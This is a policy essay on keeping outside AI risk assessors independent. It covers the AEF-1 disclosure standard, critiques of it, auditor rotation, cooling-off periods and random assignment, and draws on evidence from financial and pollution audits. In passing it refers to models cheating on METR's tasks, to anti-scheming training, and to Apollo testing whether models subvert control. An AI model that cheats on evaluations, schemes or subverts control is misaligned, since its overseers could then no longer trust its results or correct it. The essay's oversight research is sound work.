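Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let some advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down so that they could tell listeners they had none, and this made their advice less biased. Disclosure didn't have this benefit when advisers couldn't avoid the conflict.

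An AI assessor can avoid some conflicts by refusing gifts from a developer's staff and having its own employees sell their shares in the developer. It can't avoid needing the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so disclosure is least likely to help with the dependence that matters most to an assessor such as METR.

Whether disclosure helps also depends on professional norms and penalties. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased where advisers felt bound to put the person they were advising first, as in medicine, and more biased where they didn't. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure helped when listeners could pay to punish an adviser who misled them. People who read a flattering assessment of AI risks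 seldom learn that it was wrong, and have no penalty to impose if they do.

Who makes the disclosure can also matter. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Readers of a published report face little of this pressure, but a safety official meeting an assessor in person might feel it.

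### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for what outside assessors should disclose. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard, AEF-1, to December 4, 2025, and says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The organisations that have to follow the standard are therefore also the ones that wrote it. SecureBio, a member that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped to develop it and has described how it meets each part:

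| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does to meet it |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and another without safety filters, and says which it received and whether that was enough |
| Conflicts of interest | Refuses funding that depends on the result, lets no developer control its work, and discloses its funding and other potential conflicts |
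| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing |
| Methods and results | Publishes the tests, settings and results, and how long it had access |
| Sensitive information | Lets the developer identify confidential business information but not hide unfavourable findings, and says whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

AEF-1 permits fees. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

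The standard comes with a checklist, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the checklist's main provisions on conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires that the assessor "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and divides this into specific questions. One is whether anyone on the evaluation staff also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Another covers a competitor's shares in the assessor.

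AEF-1 therefore bans very little. An assessor that a developer controls fails the standard, but one with many smaller ties can pass by disclosing them. For disclosure to be enough, readers would have to judge from a list of ties how much to discount the assessor's findings, and the experiments give little reason to expect that they can.

### A job offer during an assessment

METR's report on how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of the standard, because a conflict arose during the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

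Bak-Coleman notes that METR still answered "No" to the checklist's question about working for the developer at the same time. The answer was correct, since a job candidate isn't an employee. Readers learned about the employment talks because METR described them elsewhere in its disclosures. METR's policy is broader than the checklist question, since it calls for reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain.

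The conflict was serious. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so a full-time member would have done about 40% of the work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). A job that came with shares could have been worth a great deal.

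Declining the offer ended the person's interest in the job, but couldn't change how they had worked while considering it. A colleague reviewing the work can find an error in a calculation, but would have much more trouble noticing a question that a job candidate chose not to ask in an interview. To judge the damage, a reader would want to know which parts of the report the person worked on and when the talks took place. METR has a policy of asking staff to record how anyone with a conflict contributed, so it should have this information.

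METR also disclosed Anthropic's redactions and the free tokens it received, which it used mostly for data analysis. The AP story mentioned the tokens, so some of this information reached people who would never open METR's report. In METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had made minor changes to the wording and part of the method after feedback from Anthropic. An assessor could easily have left that out, and readers can see from it that the developer had some influence on the text, even though no conclusion changed.

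### The September 2026 letter

In September 2026, the chief executives of several developers called for outside assessors to work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that could do the work, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce. The letter lists signatories' affiliations beside their names, so readers can see who might benefit.

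The letter proposes stricter financial rules than AEF-1. It says a frontier developer shouldn't own or govern an embedded assessor or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. It also asks developers to bring in several assessors with different views and give them as much access as highly privileged employees have. Assessors would publish their methods and the terms of their access, and could speak directly to the company's board. Developers could redact material only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.

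The remaining condition is that assessors are protected from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, which includes keeping their funding after such a report. Disclosure can't provide this protection, because an assessor that discloses its funding can still fear losing it.

Some current arrangements might not meet the letter's conditions. Apollo Research's planned software sales could count as significant commercial business with the developers it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month after the letter, says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, and names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Anthropic's rule about shares doesn't cover such a partnership, but the letter's rule about commercial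 business does if the business is significant.

The letter isn't binding. It describes its list as incomplete, cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms, and says far more work is needed.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman questioned in a November post whether the forum's members were independent, some people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 in reply. On December 3, Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1 had loopholes, listing them and illustrating them with a story about the children's characters Raggedy Ann and Andy.

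In the story, Ann and Andy start an AI company with money from their father. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and sets up an assessment group that their father's charity funds. While Andy is assessing the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy also worries that he would lose future invitations if he wrote a critical report. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

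The criticism about past and future jobs is correct. The checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so it misses someone who left last month or starts next month. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives two examples besides the job talks at METR. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI and came out about eight months after he left OpenAI. His recent employment doesn't appear in that report's checklist.

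A disclosure question covering earlier years would have revealed both cases, but readers still wouldn't have known how to adjust for them. Given Cunningham's complaints when he left OpenAI, readers might expect him to be too hard on the company rather than too soft.

The objection about relatives and colleagues is partly right. A sister's shares are plainly a potential conflict "relevant to the evaluation", so section 2.4's general rule would cover them if the assessor applied it honestly. But the assessor decides what is relevant, and the experiments on auditors and forensic experts suggest that people are poor judges of what influences them. A specific question is therefore safer than a general one.

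AEF-1 requires assessors to disclose ties to competitors of the developer they are assessing but doesn't forbid those ties. Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under assessment and doesn't mention its rivals. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose them to meet the standard but could carry on assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman concedes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the debate but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

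Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with future access, and no disclosure standard could. METR is candid in admitting that it might lose access, but every assessor that wants to be invited back faces the same risk, so the admission doesn't help readers tell which assessors held back criticism. In its letter, the forum at least recognises the problem by asking for protection from retaliation.

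The last objection is that an assessor's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters for assessors that Coefficient Giving funds, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. An assessor may not know what its donors own, though it could ask the largest ones. AEF-1's general rule could cover a holding the assessor knows about, but the assessor would again have to decide that it was relevant.

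Some members already do more than the checklist requires. Transluce publishes the share of its income that developers' employees donate, and METR refuses such donations. These practices are the best reply so far to Bak-Coleman's complaint, but they also support it, because an assessor could drop them and still meet the specific requirements that Bak-Coleman describes.

Adding questions to AEF-1 would take little effort, and a look-back period is an obvious improvement. These changes may not help readers much, though. AEF-1 is already about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the conflict policy that leading medical journals share. Journal reviewers in John's trial who saw complete statements rated the papers no differently.

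### What a reader would need to know

To discount a finding correctly, a reader has to know which way the conflict biases it and by how much, and the funder's name alone doesn't show that. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a fuller template for reporting AI evaluations. It covers how the developer selected the assessor, how the assessor earns its money and what incentives that creates, any conflicts of interest, and the time, computing power and access available.

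Current disclosure statements cover some of the relevant facts well. METR's November report states who paid, what help Anthropic gave in kind, who could redact the text, and whether the redactions mattered. Knowing all this is probably more useful than knowing only who paid, because early evidence from drug trials suggests that a funder's influence over a study matters more than its money.

Funding disclosures usually omit other facts, which the assessor often can't supply. Only the developer knows whether it approached other assessors first or has less favourable reports it hasn't published. A disclosure standard for assessors won't reveal assessor shopping unless developers also have to list every assessor they approached and every report they received.

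Nobody knows how much to discount a risk assessment because the developer funded it. A doctor who reads a company's trial of its own antidepressant can at least start from Oostrom's estimate of the average effect of sponsorship. Researchers have no such estimate for AI assessments, and even a good average would be a poor guide to a single report. If ten assessors each found a 10% risk, but two of them reported half that to please the developer, the average reported risk would be 9%. A reader who corrected for the average bias would raise every figure by a ninth. The eight accurate figures would become 11.1%, which is too high, and the two slanted ones 5.6%, which is still far too low.

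Disclosure may be more useful to researchers than to ordinary readers. Cochrane and Oostrom could compare company-funded trials with others only because the trials named their funders. If AI assessors recorded their fees, free tokens, past employers and redactions in the same format every time, researchers could estimate how much each one changes the findings, and readers could use those estimates. This would take many more reports than assessors have published so far.

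## Whether changing assessors at intervals helps

Disclosure does not change an assessor's reasons to please a developer. Rotation, which means replacing the assessor after a set period, is meant to weaken those reasons. An assessor that has to leave next year anyway has less future business to lose by writing a harsh report now. The replacement also brings a new perspective and, unlike the auditors Moore and colleagues described, has no earlier approval to defend.

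A regulator can require a company to change its audit firm at set intervals, or only the person in charge of the audit. Replacing the person breaks up friendships and habits, but the firm still wants to keep the client. Replacing the firm means its income from that client will end on a known date. Neither change stops an individual assessor from hoping for a job at the company. Cooling-off periods are meant to address this by requiring a gap between working for a company and assessing it, in either order.

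### Rules for auditors and rating agencies

The United States requires audit partners to rotate but lets audit firms keep the same client indefinitely. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both step aside after five years. The act's cooling-off rule also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, asked whether firms should rotate too. Many companies and audit firms objected, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea.

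The European Union went further in 2014, requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow twenty if the company puts the work out to tender. The old firm must then stay away for four years. California requires companies that report greenhouse gas emissions to change verification firms every six years.

A 2013 EU rule requires rotation in a small part of the ratings market: debt backed by other securitised debt, which included some of the CDOs that failed in 2008. After four years, an agency has to stop rating new deals of this kind backed by assets from the same originator. The limit does not apply if at least four agencies each rate more than a tenth of the outstanding deals, on the theory that issuers then have enough choice. But it is doubtful that more choice for issuers is a good thing, given what happened when Fitch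 competed with Moody's and S&P.

### Italy and Spain

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975, so researchers have decades of forced changes to study. For many years, a firm served a three-year term that the company could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years.

Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that an incoming audit firm worked 17% more hours than normal in its first year but charged 16% less, then charged more than normal in later years. The outgoing firm's last bill was 7% higher than normal, and they found no sign that it reduced its effort. The worst result was that companies' reported earnings were less reliable in the first three of an audit firm's nine years than in the later ones.

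A second Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta, 2016), gives more support to rotation. It compared the three terms, of which only the first two leave an audit firm hoping for renewal. It measured how much of a company's earnings rested on accounting estimates that the company's circumstances didn't explain, and found that auditors were more conservative in the third term, as one would expect if the hope of renewal makes them lenient. But an audit firm also knows its client better in the seventh year than in the first, and the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

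Either way, the best work came at the end. That favours one long, non-renewable appointment over several short ones that the client can renew. Italy later switched to a single nine-year term.

In 1988 Spain introduced a nine-year limit on how long an audit firm could keep a client, but repealed it in 1995, before any firm had been forced out. Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009), in *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, compared audit reports on financially distressed companies from before and after the repeal. Auditors were no more willing to warn that a company might fail while the limit was in force. Because the rule had not yet replaced any auditors, the study tests only whether the prospect of rotation made them more independent.

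### Factory inspectors who come back

The evidence on changing individual assessors is cleaner and comes from factory audits. Western brands pay auditing companies to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

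Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, 6.2 instead of an average of 6.5. Factories also improve between audits, and the second audit found nearly one violation fewer than the first. A simple comparison would therefore have exaggerated the effect of a returning auditor, so Short and colleagues adjusted for this improvement and compared each factory with itself. The auditing company assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to the better factories.

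A lower count could mean that the returning auditor missed problems, excused them, or knew the place well enough to rule out some false alarms. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but Short and colleagues lean towards the first two, because returning auditors may look where they looked last time and come to see things as the managers do.

New auditors recorded slightly more violations, but other features of the team mattered as much. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained auditor was associated with 0.14 more violations, so having two fewer courses would cancel out the benefit of a new auditor. Mixed-gender teams recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams.

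Audit teams recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid (5.9 instead of 6.5). Rotating staff to reduce their familiarity with the factory would increase the number recorded by about half as much as having the brand pay.

Short and colleagues advise brands to insist that auditing companies rotate their staff. Few of the audit managers they interviewed worried about sending the same people back, and several said it saved time and money. The advice goes to the brands because they nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay. A brand has some reason to want violations found. In AI, the equivalent advice would go to the developer, which, like the factory, is the party being assessed.

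### Cooling-off periods

Rotating staff does not remove an assessor's incentive to favor a developer that might later hire them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines credit analysts who left to work for a company they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more favorably than other agencies did. They didn't favor the other companies they rated in this way, so general leniency doesn't explain the difference.

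*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit roles. A one-year rule on arrivals would have kept Tom Cunningham off the OpenAI part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which came out about eight months after he left OpenAI. It would not have covered the METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment of Anthropic's research speed. To cover that case, METR or Anthropic would need to bar anyone who assessed the company from joining it for a year or two afterwards. That would make a job offer worth less to the assessor, and the company might not make one.

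OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the protocols for its 2026 pilot. Transluce, describing its own terms, mentions no cooling-off period but says OpenAI can screen its staff for conflicts of interest. That screening makes sense for OpenAI because it could catch someone about to join a rival. But an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI is a danger to the public rather than to OpenAI, so the company isn't the natural party to screen for that conflict.

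Cooling-off periods also exclude people who know the company well. Tomek Korbak, one of the pilot's critics, worked on safety at OpenAI and was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired Korbak and two other safety employees, according to NPR. Few people would know better where an assessor should look, but a strict cooling-off rule would bar Korbak from assessing OpenAI until much of that knowledge was out of date. Still, readers might reasonably wonder whether someone OpenAI had fired could assess it fairly. One compromise is to let recent employees suggest questions to an assessor but take no part in judging the answers.

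### Four assessors and five developers

Suppose there are four qualified assessors, A to D, and five developers. Each developer needs one assessor a year and can't use the same one again until it has used the other three.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | A |
| 2 | B | C | D | A | B |
| 3 | C | D | A | B | C |
| 4 | D | A | B | C | D |
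| 5 | A | B | C | D | A |

At least one assessor always has two clients, because there are more developers than assessors. Each assessor returns to the same developer after three years away. If the rules also required the four-year absence that the EU imposes on audit firms, no assessor would be eligible to assess Developer 1 in year 5. Two-year terms would solve that, because each assessor would then be away for six years.

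Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further. If Developer 1 owned shares in B, it would have only three assessors left and would use each one every third year. If two were ruled out, it would alternate between the other two.

Suppose each assessment pays $1 million. Without rotation, an assessor that worked for Developer 1 for ten years would earn $10 million from it. Under the table's schedule, the assessor would serve in years 1, 5 and 9 and earn $3 million, so offending Developer 1 would cost it much less. But the five developers would still pay the four assessors $50 million in total, and each assessor would earn $12 million or $13 million. Each would depend less on any one developer and more on the five as a group. If developers tell each other which assessors are difficult, and are free to choose their own, a harsh report on one developer could still cost an assessor work from the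 others.

Actual practice is far from this schedule. OpenAI used Apollo Research and METR for its o1 model and uses both again in the current pilot. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, five months before OpenAI announced the pilot. OpenAI has also worked with METR on stress-testing its monitors and has provisionally agreed to do so again, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. Before its six weeks began, Transluce announced that it and OpenAI intended to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027. A ten-year limit like the European one wouldn't affect any of these arrangements, since METR's first listed evaluation dates from March 2023 and the limit would first apply in 2033.

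Changing assessors would address a problem with Apollo Research's evaluation of OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the pilot builds on joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. If OpenAI still uses those methods, Apollo, unlike a new assessor, will partly be judging something it helped to improve.

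### What a newcomer has to relearn

The same history also makes Apollo a good choice. It already knows how OpenAI trains its models and what OpenAI has tried against scheming. If a new assessor needed four weeks to learn a developer's systems, that would use up a quarter of Apollo's four months and two thirds of Transluce's six weeks. The 17% of extra hours in Italy probably underestimates the extra work, because companies keep their accounts under shared standards, while AI developers build their internal systems however they like.

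*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly. Annual rotation would fit badly with that schedule, since the first of every four reports would come from people still learning about the developer. Rotating part of the team every six months would lose less knowledge, but the assessment firm would still have an interest in being rehired.

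Rotation has two further drawbacks that audit clients mostly don't face. After four years of the schedule above, every assessor would have worked inside every developer, which gives developers a stronger reason to redact information and limit access. Rotation would also interrupt series of measurements. METR's time horizons are useful partly because one organisation measures many developers' models in much the same way. If METR could see each developer's unreleased models only one year in four, part of any jump in the trend might come from the change of assessor.

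### When the developer picks the successor

None of the schedules so far account for developers choosing their assessors. Suppose the four assessors would score the same model's risk at 42, 47, 53 and 58, an average of 50, and the developer knows this from their earlier reports. A developer that wants a low score will pick the most lenient assessor the rules allow.

| Rule | Assessors the developer uses | Average score |
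|---|---|---|
| No rotation | The most lenient one | 42 |
| An assessor must sit out one term | The two most lenient, in turn | 44.5 |
| An assessor must sit out two terms | The three most lenient | 47.3 |
| An assessor must sit out three terms | All four | 50 |

So rotation can help even when the developer chooses the assessor, but only by using up the lenient ones. Under the weaker rules, the two strictest assessors might never get work from this developer, and the others would notice why. Under the strictest rule, all four get the same amount of work, and the developer controls only the order. It could still save the toughest assessor for a year with no major release planned. If assessment is voluntary, it could skip that year's assessment.

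A small pool therefore has the advantage of limiting a developer's choice of lenient assessors. If the field grew to twenty assessors with scores spread evenly from 40 to 60, a developer could obey the three-term rule using only the four most lenient and get an average score below 42. Everyone would lose time to relearning systems, while the scores stayed about where the developer wanted them. The field needs more assessors for other reasons, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for it to grow quickly. As it grows, a rotation rule that doesn't control who comes next will become less effective.

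Rotation also gives a developer an excuse to drop a critical assessor. Outsiders may ask questions if the assessor is dropped straight after a critical report, but the developer doesn't have to explain the change if the term has run out. A long fixed term that the developer can neither renew nor cut short would be safer than frequent changes, since the assessor couldn't lose the job for being critical or win another term by being agreeable. But the developer would still make the first appointment, and a term of, say, nine years would give it a strong incentive to choose someone it expected to be lenient.

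## Taking the choice and the payment out of the developer's hands

Rotating auditors wasn't enough to keep pollution audits honest in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an outside firm each year to measure what they released into the air and water, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The state could also decertify dishonest auditors. Yet when economists began working with the pollution regulator in 2009, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told them the reports were unreliable.

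*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. The researchers also had independent experts check the auditors' readings. The randomisation and these checks make the evidence stronger than that from any study of disclosure or rotation.

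### The trial in Gujarat

The trial covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor at random for each factory, which had to accept it.
- **A fixed fee.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever they found. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average. This was less than a proper audit would have cost at most factories, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.
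- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

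Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at factories that still hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, because the factory then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

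Across all pollutants, the auditors hired by factories falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned them than when a factory had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

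The new rules lowered factories' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group also affect the result, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

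The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest AI assessment might likewise change little unless someone is prepared to act on it.

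### Why the parts can't be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat checks together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also argue that each measure depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Checks are a weak deterrent if factories hire their own auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

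Reported pollution at the assigned factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other factories when the accuracy bonus began, after falling during the first year. The timing suggests that the bonus contributed to the jump, but every assigned factory got it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could also have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a repeat check at one of their clients.

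The team also tested extra government inspections. Its report to the trial's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes how retired officials raised the number of inspections from about two a year to four. The regulator cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. More scrutiny may therefore do less than better incentives, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

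The trial is good evidence for the full set of reforms, but it doesn't show that routing payment through a central fund would work by itself. An AI law that did this but let developers choose their assessors would copy only one of those reforms.

The trial also doesn't show how long the improvement would last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors. In a similar case in American accounting, KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because some of its staff had used leaked information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect.

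Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so regulators can't steer the choice either, and each factory pays a fixed amount. The payment is independent because industry supplies the money but doesn't control who gets it. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by 3ie, which funded the trial, attributes the reform to unusual local conditions, including court supervision, public protest and a shared belief that the old system had failed. AI developers have called for outside assessors, but they haven't agreed that choosing their own assessors is a problem.

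### Assigned auditors in South Korea

South Korea has assigned financial auditors for much longer than Gujarat has assigned pollution auditors. Since about 1990, its regulator has picked the auditor for companies with warning signs such as heavy debt or past accounting violations. In *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi (2009) found that these companies relied less than others on accounting estimates that their circumstances didn't explain. Such estimates are a common sign of earnings manipulation.

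The regulator had chosen these companies because they seemed likely to manipulate their accounts, which makes the result more impressive. But a company that knows the regulator is watching may behave better whoever audits it, so the assigned auditor may not be the only cause of the result.

After a large accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo, a 2017 law extended assignment to ordinary listed companies. A company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. The first assignments covered accounts for 2020, and Samsung Electronics had to replace its auditor of about four decades. This wider scheme could be a fairer test because it includes companies with no warning signs, but its first year coincided with the pandemic.

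According to the regulator, fees more than doubled on average in 2018 for companies that moved from an auditor they had chosen to an assigned one. Some of the increase may have paid for more work at riskier companies. But a company that can't go elsewhere also has little power to bargain, and businesses complained. Gujarat avoided this problem by setting the fee as well as choosing the auditor. An AI scheme would have to do the same, or a developer's only permitted assessor could charge whatever it liked.

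### The American plan to assign credit raters

After the 2008 crisis, the United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken. It would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose the agency that gave each new structured product, such as a CDO, its first rating. Issuers would still have paid, and they could have bought further ratings from agencies they chose, but investors would have had at least one rating that the issuer hadn't shopped for.

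House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which told the SEC to study the idea first and required it to create an assignment system only if it judged one necessary or appropriate. In December 2012 the SEC's staff reported on Franken's board and several alternatives. One relied on an existing rule that let rating agencies see data on deals they hadn't been hired to rate, so that they could publish unsolicited ratings. Others would have had investors pay for ratings, which has a mixed record. The staff recommended a public discussion rather than any particular system. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 and never adopted an assignment rule.

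Critics had mainly objected that investors might treat an assigned rating as approved by the government, that agencies with guaranteed work might put less effort into it, and that the board would struggle to reward accuracy because defaults can take years to appear. Franken's supporters could reply that investors already relied too heavily on ratings, and that issuers had been rewarding leniency. Nobody ran a trial to settle the argument, so the plan's fate isn't evidence that assignment would have failed, though it does show how easily a study requirement can replace a reform.

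All three objections apply to AI, and slow feedback is a bigger problem there because a claim that catastrophe is unlikely may never be tested.

### Drawing lots for an AI assessor

Random assignment would immediately fix a weakness of rotation. In the rotation example, four assessors would score a model's risk at 42, 47, 53 and 58. A developer free to choose would pick the one who gives 42. With a random draw, the score would average 50 from the first year, and no assessor would have to sit out a term. Adding assessors to the pool makes rotation less effective, but it wouldn't change the average under random assignment unless the new assessors were stricter or more lenient overall.

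Developers would want some say over who assesses them, if only for security, as OpenAI has over Transluce's staff. But a developer that could veto one assessor would reject the strictest, and the average score would fall from 50 to 47.3, or to 44.5 with two vetoes. It would be safer to remove assessors with a conflict of interest before the draw and require the developer to prove any security objection to a third party.

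With a single draw, the result would still depend heavily on luck, because one developer might get the assessor who says 42 and another the one who says 58. Assigning two assessors and publishing both reports would reduce the role of luck, at about twice the cost. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year, because each new auditor has to learn the client's business.

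Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI assessments. If an auditor makes 15 factory visits and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be. At the same rate, an AI assessor that completes three assessments a year would have only a 49% chance of having one repeated that year. To raise that chance to 96%, an overseer would have to repeat about two thirds of the assessments.

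Two honest AI assessors may also disagree far more than two technicians sampling the same chimney. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. If assessors earned a bonus for matching a second team, they might choose the most conventional method instead of the best one. An overseer could more easily rerun an assessor's own tests from saved settings. This would catch invented or careless results but not a badly chosen question.

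Assignment doesn't guarantee access either. Even in Gujarat, where factories could be closed for not filing an audit, roughly three in ten factories in the trial filed none in a given year.

### Six designs for AI

Most proposals for AI change some of Gujarat's four parts and leave others alone.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
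| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Developers withdraw or gain control of the fund |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a government list | The developer | The licensing agency | Developers pick the most lenient licence holder |
| Industry-funded regulator | The regulator | Developers jointly | A government agency | Industry dominates the board |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, which pays for mistakes | The worst disasters cost more than the insurer can pay |
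| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Legislators and public auditors | Politicians discourage unwelcome findings |
| Philanthropy | Donors, or the assessor itself | Donors | Donors and other researchers | Donors' views shape the field, and developers refuse access |

### A pooled fund

The proposal in Tech Policy Press is closest to the Gujarat model. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. In 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per developer. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, choose and pay them, and rotate them. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

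*Frontier AI Auditing* very loosely estimates that a basic assessment costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. At those prices, a single $10 million contribution would pay for at least 16 basic assessments a year, which is probably more than the few existing assessors could carry out.

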